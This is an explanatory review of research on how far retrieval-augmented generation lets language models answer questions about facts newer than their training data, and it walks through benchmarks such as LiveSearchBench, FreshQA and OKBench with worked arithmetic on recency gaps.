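# Does retrieval close the gap between what a language model remembers and what is true now?

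## Parametric memory, retrieval and three meanings of the gap

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit those documents well. Training also stores many facts in the weights, which is why a model can name the capital of France without looking it up. A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights alone. The weights don't change after training, so this memory becomes outdated when, for example, a company changes its chief executive. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Recent studies disagree about how much of the gap between memory and current facts retrieval closes, partly because they use the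 same name for different measurements.

### How facts get into the weights

A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. To study how this happens, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies, each giving a made-up person's birthplace, university, employer and a few other details. No detail could be inferred from another, so a right answer had to come from recall. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Their performance then stalled at the level expected of a system that knew those statistics but nothing about any individual. The stall lasted longer when the biographies covered more people. The models began to link details to names only after it ended.

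The model was developing its mechanism for recall during the stall. According to earlier research that Zucchet and colleagues draw on, an early layer combines the pieces of a name into one internal representation. The feed-forward layers after it use that representation like a database key to retrieve the information associated with it. A late layer then selects the detail the sentence requires. The early and late steps rely on attention, which moves information between positions in a text. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the stall disappeared.

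One can overwrite a single entry in a database without changing the others, but training a language model on new facts can damage the ones it already stores. When Zucchet and colleagues then trained their models on new people, the associations already in the feed-forward layers deteriorated quickly. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model through its initial training and found that it kept forgetting facts as well as learning them.

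A model may also store a fact that it cannot produce on request. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the text that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (who played at this club, and at which club did they play). The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% when they answered without extra reasoning first. A wrong answer from memory therefore does not show that the fact is missing. The study deliberately used facts that do not change with time. When a fact does change, the weights may hold two versions, and the model can recall the wrong one.

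### Where the store ends

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains that continuing to train a large model on new text is often impractical and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new data damages what the model had already learned. Developers therefore release a model with a fixed cutoff and seldom make major updates before the next release. For example, the Paris city council elected Emmanuel Grégoire to succeed Anne Hidalgo as mayor on 29 March 2026, as the City of Paris announced in *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026). A model whose training data stops in January 2026 still has Hidalgo as mayor in its weights.

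A model's stated training cutoff is only approximate. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the true cutoff may be a few months later, partly because the stated date may cover only the initial training and not data about user preferences that the developer collected afterward. Only the release date is a firm upper bound. Models can also give answers that were already out of date at their cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models with a cutoff around 2023 on 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways, and some of the answers were correct only for earlier years.

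Vietnam, which went from 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025, is a clearer example. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change and found that at least 20 had learned of it. Yet when those models were given an old address and asked which province it was in, with no mention of a date, 14 of them named the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question restored the correct answers, for some models in every case. These models had learned the new map but defaulted to the old one. A model's memory can therefore be out of date even about events before its training cutoff, and a later cutoff does not by itself fix that.

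In 2021 *Mind the Gap*, by Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, measured this ageing by training pairs of models on equal amounts of text. The first model in each pair was trained on nothing later than September 2017, while the second was also trained on text from 2018 and 2019. On articles from those two years, the first model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was up to 16% higher, and the difference grew month by month. Predictions of names and numbers worsened most. The researchers also wrote 438 questions about who held which government post in 2019 and had models answer them closed-book, from parametric memory alone. Models whose training data ended further before 2019 were substantially less accurate.

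In another test, two models answered questions about 2009 when given the relevant article. One was trained on news up to the end of 2008 and the other on news up to the end of 2009. Both scored 0.47 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The older model matched the newer one because it could copy the answer from the article. This is encouraging for retrieval, but the test was easy because each question came with the right article, no second article contradicted it, and the older model was only a year behind.

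### How retrieval works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name, usually shortened to RAG. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together, and these vectors made up the index. A second network turned each question into a vector, and the system looked up the passages whose vectors matched it best, typically five or ten. It joined each passage to the question and passed them to a language model, which wrote the answer. Lewis and colleagues called the index non-parametric memory, to distinguish it from the parametric memory in the language model's weights.

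In symbols, with x for the question, y for an answer and z for a passage:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z), summing over the retrieved passages z

The term p(z|x) is the weight the retriever gives passage z for question x, based on how well the vectors for the question and the passage match. The term p(y|x,z) is the probability that the language model writes answer y when its input contains both the question and that passage. The sum combines these terms over all the passages to give the overall probability of the answer.

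Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the question about the mayor the retriever returns an old profile of Hidalgo with weight 0.6 and a report on Grégoire's election with weight 0.4. Suppose also that the language model gives the name supported by whichever page it has with probability 0.9, and the other name with probability 0.05. Grégoire then gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, and Hidalgo gets 0.56. The retriever found the right page and the model used both pages well, but Hidalgo still scores higher because the stale page matched the question better and neither term in the formula refers to a date.

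Later systems commonly skip the sum and place the top passages together in a single input. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with five passages at a time. A search agent decides when to search, writes its own queries and may search repeatedly. Both approaches keep the formula's division between selecting text and producing an answer from it.

Retrieval improved accuracy from the start. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAG scored 44.5% on exact match, which accepts only the same string as the reference answer. A closed-book model with 11 billion weights scored 34.5%, although RAG's answer-writing model had only 400 million. The experiment most directly relevant to freshness used 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With an index from 2016, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly,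 and with an index from 2018, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When Lewis and colleagues mismatched the index and the year, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The model's weights were the same throughout. But each index was a single snapshot of Wikipedia, so swapping it removed the old pages when it added the new ones, whereas the live web keeps both.

### What "closing the gap" can mean

In the weakest sense, closing the gap means that a model can answer questions about new facts at all. Asked who the mayor of Paris is, the January 2026 model can only answer Hidalgo or refuse when it works from memory, but it can answer Grégoire when its input includes a current page. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as drifted for a given model if the recorded answer at the model's cutoff differs from the recorded answer now. One of the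 models it tested, asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, named Tom Wolf, whom Josh Shapiro had already succeeded. Across six models, standard methods for detecting uncertainty or error distinguished drifted facts from unchanged ones barely better than chance. Answering even half of the questions about drifted facts correctly would be a substantial improvement, and the swap of Wikipedia indexes is evidence that retrieval can achieve it.

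On a stricter reading, closing the gap means reaching parity, with no recency gap left. The recency gap is the difference in accuracy between older facts and facts newer than the cutoff, with the same method used on both. To measure it, one would ask about the mayor of Paris and also about a mayor elsewhere who took office years before the cutoff and is still serving. Retrieval can greatly raise accuracy on new facts and still leave a recency gap, because it helps with old facts as well. Singh and colleagues compared retrieval from fresh text with retrieval from text that their models had already seen in training, and the familiar text kept 72 to 92% of the benefit. Much of what retrieval provides is therefore easier access to information already in the weights. Their models were small, with at most 3 billion weights, and the tests did not concern recent events, so the percentages may not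 carry over. Even so, a rise in accuracy on new facts is little evidence of parity unless the rise on old facts is reported too.

On the most demanding reading, closing the gap means that every answer reflects the present, even when the user hasn't asked whether anything has changed. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests this. In one case, the direct question is whether Hidalgo is currently mayor of Paris. In the indirect version, a user organising a summit on the "15-minute city", an urban planning idea, wants suggestions for leaders of major European capitals to sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. An answer that proposes Hidalgo is out of date, although nothing in the request hints that the office has changed hands. For officials who had left their posts, models using their providers' own search tools and set to reason at length did worse on the indirect requests than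 on the direct questions, by a median of 15 percentage points.

Phukan and colleagues based that figure only on requests for which a model, with search switched off, had recommended the departed official three times out of three. The outdated assumption is strong in these requests, so a random sample of users' requests would probably give a smaller number. Still, the same tools could usually find the change when somebody asked about it. A system can therefore answer questions about new facts, even reaching parity when the questions are plain, and still recommend a mayor who has left.

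### The chain from question to answer

For retrieval to correct an outdated memory, the model has to search, the search has to find the right page, and the model has to use that page correctly. In the pledge example, the model may never check who is mayor. It may search for Hidalgo and the 15-minute city and get only pages from before the election. Or it may have the news of Grégoire's election in its input and recommend Hidalgo anyway.

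Two tests help to locate a failure. Closed-book testing removes all documents to show what memory contributes. Gold-evidence testing gives the model documents known to contain what the correct answer needs, so it tests only how well the model uses evidence, not whether it can find it. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) use gold-evidence testing to diagnose wrong answers. They first rerun the model on the gold evidence alone. If it fails again, it cannot interpret the evidence. If it succeeds, they add back the other retrieved documents. A failure at that point means that one or more distractors, retrieved documents that support a wrong answer, misled the model. They also check the queries and results separately to establish whether the search had gone wrong earlier.

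GPT-5.4 correctly answered 48.6% of the questions that Hu and colleagues collected about rapidly changing matters from memory, and 70.1% with search. A model cannot recall what happened after its training, so the score from memory suggests that many of the answers were older than the training cutoff. An overall score on such a set combines results for old and new facts.

Small losses at each step of retrieval add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model searches in 90% of the cases where it should, finds the right page in 90% of those searches, and uses the right page correctly 90% of the time. Retrieval then gives a correct answer in about 73% of the cases where the model should search (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Making any one step perfect would raise that only to 81%.

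This leaves out the questions a model answers correctly from memory when a retrieval step fails, which happens at different rates for old and new facts. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, the system was still right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Suppose, again with an invented number, that memory supplies the right answer in 60% of the failed cases for old facts and in none for new ones. Accuracy on old facts is then 0.729 + 0.271 × 0.6, or about 89%, against 73% on new facts. The recency gap is 16 points even though every step of retrieval worked equally well on both. The 89% is optimistic in one respect, since it assumes that a bad page never causes a model to get a question wrong that it would have got right unaided.

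## What retrieval adds on facts newer than the model

Measuring a recency gap requires two sets of questions that differ in the age of the facts and in as little else as possible. In *LiveSearchBench*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one automatic procedure to write both sets, then tested the same models on them with and without retrieval. Their results support their conclusion that retrieval helps but does not close the gap. It is less clear from the results whether retrieval narrows or widens the gap, and how much of the gap comes from the newness of the facts.

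### What older question sets measure

Zhou and colleagues began with six established question sets. In some, such as Natural Questions, most questions need a single fact. Others, such as HotpotQA, contain multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. Each model got one attempt per question with search and k attempts from memory alone. The memory-only attempts counted as a success if any one was right, a measure called pass@k. As k grew, memory alone often matched or beat search, especially on the multi-hop sets, where the researchers suspect search sometimes brought in distracting or outdated pages.

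The comparison favours memory, because search got only one attempt. If a model had a 10% chance (an invented number) of answering correctly on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Someone who doesn't know which of the 16 answers is right can't benefit from this, so the experiment doesn't justify switching search off. It does show that the models could often produce the answers without documents. A good score with search on these sets is therefore weak evidence that search supplied the answer, and the sets can't show what happens when the model has no memory of the answer.

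### Questions from the edits to a database

Volunteers and automated programs edit Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. For example, the triple (ICLR 2026, country, Brazil) records that the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is in Brazil. Zhou and colleagues compared two snapshots of Wikidata and kept the triples that appeared only in the later one, including those that replaced an earlier value. They used snapshots from May and August 2025 for the new batch of questions, and from September and December 2021 for the old batch.

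Many of these triples would make poor questions, so the procedure removed relations such as links to images and official websites, and entities whose names were ambiguous or whose entries were incomplete. It also removed duplicates, statements that contradicted others, and statements that Wikidata's editors had marked as deprecated.

The remaining triples became questions at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 turns a single triple into a question, such as "In which country will the ICLR2026 conference be held?" Level 2 starts from the answer and adds clues until no other answer fits. For Cristiano Ronaldo, the question is "Which football player has played for Real Madrid, Juventus, and Al Nassr?" Level 3 makes a clue vaguer, so that Al Nassr becomes "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another relation to follow.

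At every level, the procedure ran the question as a database query on the later snapshot and kept it only if the query returned exactly one answer. For a two-clue question, this meant that exactly one entity fit both clues. The check guarantees a single answer only within Wikidata, which is incomplete, so a second player might fit all the clues without his entry showing it.

Each batch had 300 questions, with 150 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 50 at level 3. Five PhD researchers checked the triples and reasoning behind all 600 questions. Zhou and colleagues then tested four open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, whose training ended before the 2025 facts appeared, and scored every answer by exact match. Every retrieval method used up to three passages from Google results.

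The table gives the results for the smallest and largest of Alibaba's Qwen models. Here RAG means searching and then answering. In Search-o1, the model reasons between searches. Search-R1 and SSRL also train it to do so. The Search-R1 figures are for the version trained from a base model, which did slightly better than the one trained from an instruction-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues tested SSRL only on models with 3 billion weights.

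| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, 2021 facts | Qwen2.5-3B, 2025 facts | Qwen2.5-14B, 2021 facts | Qwen2.5-14B, 2025 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 11.7 | 2.8 | 20.9 | 7.0 |
| RAG | 36.3 | 16.1 | 52.8 | 26.6 |
| Search-o1 | 15.3 | 6.7 | 21.1 | 8.3 |
| Search-R1 | 38.0 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 28.4 |
| SSRL | 35.7 | 14.0 | – | – |

### A higher ratio and a wider gap

From memory, Qwen2.5-14B scored 20.9% on the 2021 facts and 7.0% on the 2025 facts, a recency gap of 13.9 percentage points. With RAG it scored 52.8% and 26.6%, a gap of 26.2 points. Retrieval raised both scores but nearly doubled the gap in percentage points. In relative terms the gap narrowed, because accuracy on the 2025 facts rose from a third of accuracy on the 2021 facts (7.0 / 20.9 = 0.33) to half (26.6 / 52.8 = 0.50).

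The ratio rose for all four models with RAG, to between 0.44 and 0.56. The gap in points widened for the three Qwen models and barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.5, for Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta.

The gap widened partly because retrieval raised the maximum it could reach. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-14B got only 20.9% of the old facts right, so the gap could not have exceeded 20.9 points even if the model had got all the new ones wrong. Retrieval lifted the old score above 50%, which made a much larger gap possible.

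The share of closed-book error that retrieval removed is a fairer comparison of the two batches. On the old facts, the model was wrong 79.1% of the time from memory and 47.2% of the time with RAG, a reduction of 40%. On the new facts, the error rate fell from 93.0% to 73.4%, a reduction of 21%. Retrieval removed a smaller share of the error on the new facts even though there was more to remove, which is harder to explain as an effect of arithmetic.

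Zhou and colleagues write that the benefit of retrieval is only moderate on the 2021 batch and substantially larger on the 2025 batch, and they plot the improvement in both percentage points and relative terms. On their project page, they report a relative improvement over answering from memory of 137.8% for 2021 and 308.3% for 2025. In points, their tables show the opposite order. Averaged over the four models and all the retrieval methods, the gain is about 21 points on the old facts and 13.5 on the new. The relative figure for 2025 is so large mainly because the models got so few answers right from memory. A model that gets 3% of its answers right from memory and gains 9 points with retrieval has improved by 300%, but 88% of its answers are still wrong.

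The recency gap itself is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The percentages in the table weight the three levels equally, so the 50 hardest questions count as much as the 150 easiest. Converting them back to counts gives Qwen2.5-14B with RAG 179 correct answers on the 300 old questions and 88 on the 300 new ones.

### What else differed between the two batches

The two batches of questions came from the same procedure but were not matched for difficulty, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 questions may have been harder. The level 1 results suggest one reason. On the 2021 facts, Qwen2.5-14B with Search-R1 scored higher on level 1 questions, which ask for a single fact, than on level 2 questions (73.3% versus 61.0%), as one would expect. On the 2025 facts, it scored lower on level 1 than on level 2 (29.3% versus 38.0%). The researchers attribute this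 to rare entities. A level 1 question often concerns something that is new to the database and has few pages about it, and the question offers nothing else to search for. The extra clues in level 2 questions help the search engine find the right subject.

The web had also had four more years to cover the 2021 facts. The gap is still real, because somebody who asks about last month's news faces the same shortage of pages. But sparse coverage is one reason retrieval fails on new facts, so the gap doesn't show that models are bad at using new information once they have it. Many new facts are also widely reported, such as the election of a new mayor of Paris, and a test made up largely of obscure entities provides little evidence about questions of that kind.

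The 2025 batch may also include old facts. In *WiDiff*, which describes a tool for extracting changes from Wikidata's edit history, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) point out that people edit Wikidata for several reasons. Some edits record an event such as an election result, others correct an error or improve the data, and some are vandalism or part of a dispute between editors. If someone added a nineteenth-century painter's birthplace in June 2025, the method of *LiveSearchBench* would count it as a 2025 fact, even if the birthplace had been in print for a hundred years.

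Zhou and colleagues don't give the share of such facts, which could make the measured gap either too small or too large. A model might know the birthplace from its training, which would make the 2025 batch too easy and the gap too small. But a fact that Wikidata still lacked in 2025, after more than a decade of editing, is likely to be obscure, and models score lower on obscure facts whatever their date. The longer questions have a related weakness. Only the triple that starts a question has to be new, and the other clues can come from anywhere in the later snapshot, so a model could sometimes identify the answer from old clues alone.

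At least one flaw probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The answers to the old batch come from the December 2021 snapshot, but the models searched the web in 2025. If a club changed its coach in between and the question gave no date, a model that found the current coach would be marked wrong. Retrieval may therefore have done better on the old facts than the table suggests.

A revised version of the study, *An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, partly separates these causes. It has 1,000 questions and includes leading commercial models, and it again finds a pronounced recency gap, particularly on questions that combine several clues. The researchers also ran one test that searched Wikidata itself instead of the web, and another that gave the models the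 correct supporting evidence. On single-fact questions, the main problem was that the search did not reach a page with the answer. On combined questions, models failed even when they had the correct evidence. Better search would therefore help most with single-fact questions and would leave many of the combined ones unanswered.

A better control for difficulty would compare facts of the same kind that differ only in whether they changed. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) does this to study whether models rely on the pages they cite. It uses 225 facts that changed after the models' cutoffs, on subjects including drug approvals, finance and sport, and a control group of facts that did not change. For nearly all the changed facts, every model chose from the same ten search results, so differences between models could not come from differences in what the search returned. One model answered 24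 of 103 open questions about the new facts correctly without searching, presumably by inference or guesswork. A closed-book score above zero on new facts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the facts leaked into the training data.

### FreshQA, where the gap narrowed

The first widely used test of this kind gave a more favourable result for retrieval. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, 500 of them used for testing. The test questions are divided equally among four types. Answers to never-changing questions stay fixed, answers to slow-changing questions change over several years, and answers to fast-changing questions change within a year or less ("What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie as an actor"). Questions of the fourth type have a false premise, such as asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where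 he was not allowed to play. A model gets credit for these only if it points out the mistake.

The researchers graded the answers by hand, making more than 50,000 judgments. Relaxed grading required only the main answer to be right, while strict grading required every claim in the response to be correct and current. In April 2023, models without search scored between 0.8% and 32.0% under strict grading.

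Vu and colleagues then added search with a method they called FreshPrompt, which needs no further training. It works as follows:

1. The system sends the user's question, word for word, to Google.
2. It collects the text snippets from the results, together with Google's answer box and related questions that other people have asked.
3. It labels each item with its source and date and sorts them from oldest to newest, so that the most recent stand closest to the question.
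4. It keeps the last ten items and places five worked examples in front of them, each of which reasons its way to the most up-to-date answer.
5. The model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4, reads all of this and answers.

Under strict grading, FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's overall score from 28.6% to 75.6%. The next table divides the questions with valid premises by the age of the facts, with the line at 2022, shortly after GPT-4's stated cutoff of September 2021.

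| Strict accuracy (%) | Facts from before 2022 | Facts from 2022 on | Recency gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, closed-book | 58.2 | 8.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 88.7 | 70.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-3.5, closed-book | 61.0 | 5.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 71.6 | 57.0 | 14.6 |
| Google Search alone | 67.4 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

Retrieval shrank the gap between old and new facts by nearly two thirds for GPT-4 and by almost three quarters for GPT-3.5. Some of this reduction is again arithmetic, which here makes retrieval look better, because GPT-4 already knew more than half of the old facts and could gain at most 41.8 points on them. The share of errors that retrieval removed is more comparable across the two studies. For GPT-4, the share was similar on old and new facts, at 73% and 68%, whereas for Qwen2.5-14B in *LiveSearchBench* it was 40% and 21%.

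FreshPrompt's gain on old facts depends heavily on the grading. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on them by 30.5 points under strict grading but only 9.9 under relaxed grading. GPT-4 often opened with a warning about its cutoff date or declined to answer, and strict grading allowed such warnings only when the knowledge had plainly not changed. Much of retrieval's benefit on old facts came from removing hedges and false details around answers that GPT-4 already had.

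In the last row of the table, no language model writes the answer. Vu and colleagues used the text in Google's answer box or, failing that, the snippet from the top result. This method also did 29.5 points worse on recent facts, which a language model's outdated memory cannot explain. The recent questions must have been harder to answer from a search page, most likely because more of them were about things that change often. Even with FreshPrompt, GPT-4 scored 94.4% on never-changing questions and 59.2% on fast-changing ones.

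Several differences could explain why retrieval did so much better here than in *LiveSearchBench*. GPT-4 was a far stronger model than the ones Zhou and colleagues tested. FreshQA's researchers told people to write questions that someone might type into a search engine, so the questions lean towards films, sport and well-known companies rather than rare database entries. Human graders could also accept a correct answer in different words, which exact match does not allow.

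The number of search results probably matters as well. When Vu and colleagues gave GPT-4 one item of evidence, it scored 79.4% on the old facts and 49.8% on the recent ones. With 15 items, it scored 88.7% and 72.3%. The extra items added about 9 points on old facts and more than 22 on recent ones, so the cap of three passages in *LiveSearchBench* may have lowered the models' scores more on the 2025 batch than on the 2021 batch. The order of the items made less difference. In a version that used only the snippets, GPT-4 scored 74.8% overall with the newest item last and 72.4% with the items in random order.

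FreshPrompt also raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions with false premises from 33.9% to 71.0%. Adding an explicit instruction to check the premise raised it to 77.4%, with little loss of accuracy on other questions. But the same instruction cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions with valid premises from 62.5% to 27.1%.

### Newer questions and stronger models

FreshQA has since become a much weaker test of retrieval. In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested seven newer model configurations on the latest version of FreshQA. Without internet access, the configurations scored between 55.3% and 74.3%. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, did about as well from memory as GPT-4 had done with FreshPrompt, although its test used updated answers and an automatic grader. FreshQA's maintainers update the answers but keep the questions, and many of the answers change slowly or predictably.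 Even on the fast-changing questions, the models got 34% to 47% right from memory.

The measured benefit of search on FreshQA has shrunk. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on FreshQA. The models averaged 56.4% without search and 72.6% with their providers' built-in search, a gain of 16 points compared with 47 for GPT-4. The newer models had learned many of the answers in training, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that search has become less useful.

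Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing fresh questions from the news of November and December 2025. A model drafted questions that could only be answered by combining several articles on the same event, and a person checked 200 of them. The researchers built a search system that let each model make up to five searches and open up to five pages. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 10.0% from memory and 84.5% with search when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5.2 rose from 21.5% to 74.0% with the same system and to 90.0% with OpenAI's own, although the researchers did not control how many searches OpenAI's system made. Some of the correct answers from memory were good guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several models named the CIA because of its history.

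These scores show that retrieval lets models answer questions about events too recent for their training data. The scores also varied widely for reasons unrelated to the age of the facts. Kimi K2 Thinking, another open-weight model from China, reached only 48.0%, and in 44% of cases it failed to write its search commands in the required format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% with the researchers' search system and 40.0% with Anthropic's own. A poor result on recent facts can result from either the software around a model or the model's outdated knowledge.

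Other recent tests have found similarly large gains, though the highest scores depend on the subject. On RealTimeQA, a test drawn from weekly news quizzes, the best retrieval systems improved from about 60% in 2022 to the low 80s by 2024, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). The same study found that the best chatbots correctly answered about 95% of questions written from each day's news. On the finance questions in *LiveSearch* (2026), six current models with web search scored between 70.9% and 76.7%. The correct answers to 70% of those questions changed over three consecutive days.

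*HiFi-RAG* (2025) reports that its search system's advantage grew from 16.3% on an older test set to 44.16% on questions about events after February 2025. The second figure reflects a rise from 0.202 to 0.292 in ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A better prompt, which the paper lists separately from the configuration with search, already scored 0.277, so most of the 44% gain may have come from phrasing answers in the expected way.

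The quality of the collection a model searches can matter more than whether it searches at all. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ChatGPT 5.1 on 115 questions about law from after the models' cutoffs. Answering from memory, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 for legal reasoning and for applying the right version of the law. With web search, they scored between 0.25 and 0.67 across the study's measures. When they instead retrieved from a curated collection of current law, they scored between 0.78 and 0.88. The questions were the same throughout, so their difficulty can't explain the difference between the open web and the curated collection.

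A model can still answer incorrectly when it has the right evidence. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini only the gold evidence for a selection of questions from FreshQA and two other sets, and it answered 70.8% correctly. The questions were harder than average, but better search would not have fixed the remaining 29.2%.

Most of these newer tests do not measure the recency gap because they include no old facts for comparison. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. It is modeled on BrowseComp, an OpenAI set of questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find on the web, but asks about recent, little-known facts. People needed a comparable amount of searching for both sets, which is a rough control for difficulty. Search agents scored much lower on the recent questions, and closed-book accuracy was below 2%. The researchers' explanation is that agents often guess the answer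 to an older question from memory and use search mainly to confirm it, whereas they have to discover a new fact from the evidence.

If that is right, memory should matter less when the answer is easy to find. A test by Braintrust (2026), a company that sells software for evaluating AI systems, fits this prediction. On 1,329 questions about current events, four models scored between 2.8% and 50.7% without search, and between 79.2% and 84.8% when they all used the same search service. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from about 48 points to less than 6.

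## Model size and instruction tuning

In the Braintrust test, a shared search service removed most of the differences between four models. A larger model may still store more facts and make better use of the text that retrieval adds to its input. Only the second advantage can help much with facts newer than the model's training data, because no model has stored those.

### A larger store of old facts

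Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured how much models remember with about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. A model can't work out such a date by reasoning, so it has to have stored it. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same pattern in 16 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, although Llama models recalled more than expected for their size and Gemma and Qwen models recalled less.

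Increasing model size brings diminishing returns because a few facts appear on the web very often and a great many appear rarely. Each step towards rarer facts takes much more storage. Earlier research that Li cites puts the storage limit at two to four bits per weight, and a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits.

Newer models did not store noticeably more facts than older ones of the same size, but developers keep fitting more skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, into the same number of weights. Li quotes an estimate that a 2026 model with 7 billion weights (7B) matches a 70B model from 2023 on standard tests. If reading retrieved text is a skill of this kind, a recent small model could read it as well as an older large one while knowing fewer facts.

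A larger model can also widen the recency gap, since remembering more helps mainly with old facts. In *LiveSearchBench*, when Qwen2.5 models answered from memory, the gap between their scores on 2021 and 2025 facts was 8.9 points for the 3B model, 9.9 for the 7B and 13.9 for the 14B.

### Reading the day's news

*OKBENCH* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the second advantage with questions about the day's news. Its program collects articles that outlets such as the BBC and Reuters published in the past 24 hours. GPT-4.1 writes five questions about each article, each with four answer options, and then discards any that are vague or mention "the article". One question was what percentage of GDP the British prime minister had announced for defence as of 26 February 2025. A day's news yields about 2,000 questions and costs about $4 to process.

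The researchers tested models on 2,350 questions from 22 March 2025. Each model answered from memory, then with the article the question was based on, and then with the top three articles from a keyword search of that day's news. In a second version of the test, the models wrote the answer instead of choosing it. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

| Weights | Choosing, from memory (%) | Choosing, with search results (%) | Choosing, with the right article (%) | Writing, from memory (%) | Writing, with the right article (%) |
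|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 28.2 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 4.5 | 70.9 |
| 1.5B | 41.7 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 7.0 | 85.5 |
| 3B | 45.4 | 92.2 | 94.5 | 7.0 | 86.9 |
| 7B | 50.0 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 9.4 | 89.6 |
| 14B | 52.9 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 10.4 | 84.7 |
| 32B | 55.8 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 11.4 | 91.0 |
| 72B | 56.3 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 13.8 | 90.9 |

Answering from memory, the largest model chose the right option 28 percentage points more often than the smallest. On MMLU-Pro, a test of established knowledge, the gap between them was 56 points. Much of the 28-point gap probably comes from old knowledge too. A model trained on months of election coverage can rule out some options in a question about the latest development. Some questions weren't about news, such as one about when Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. Four students reviewed a sample of 200 similar questions and judged only 66% to be both clear and fresh.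 When the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, the largest model's advantage fell to 9 points, and even GPT-4o was correct only 17.7% of the time.

When models were given the right article, accuracy rose sharply with size up to about 1.5B parameters and very little beyond 3B. The 1B models from Google and Meta scored below 60%, while the next sizes up, 4B and 3B respectively, scored above 91%. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the limited reading ability of very small models. The multiple-choice format may explain part of the gap, because the 0.5B model scored 70.9% when it had to write the answer but 55.2% when it only had to choose one.

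Above that threshold, search helped far more than size. The 1.5B model scored 86.0% with search results, while a model 48 times larger scored 56.3% without them. But the test makes reading easy. The answers are names, numbers or short phrases copied from the article, and the collection covers a single day, so it contains no older articles whose answers have since changed.

### When a small model gets a poor passage

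Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, came to a much less favourable conclusion about small models. Even with a passage containing the text of the correct answer, the 7B Qwen2.5 model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA it had got wrong from memory. In OKBench, the same model chose the right answer 95.2% of the time when it had the article.

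Some of the difference comes from the set-up. Pandey compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to save memory, which can reduce accuracy, and graded by exact match. Counting answers that matched only partly or were too wordy would have raised the score to about 21%.

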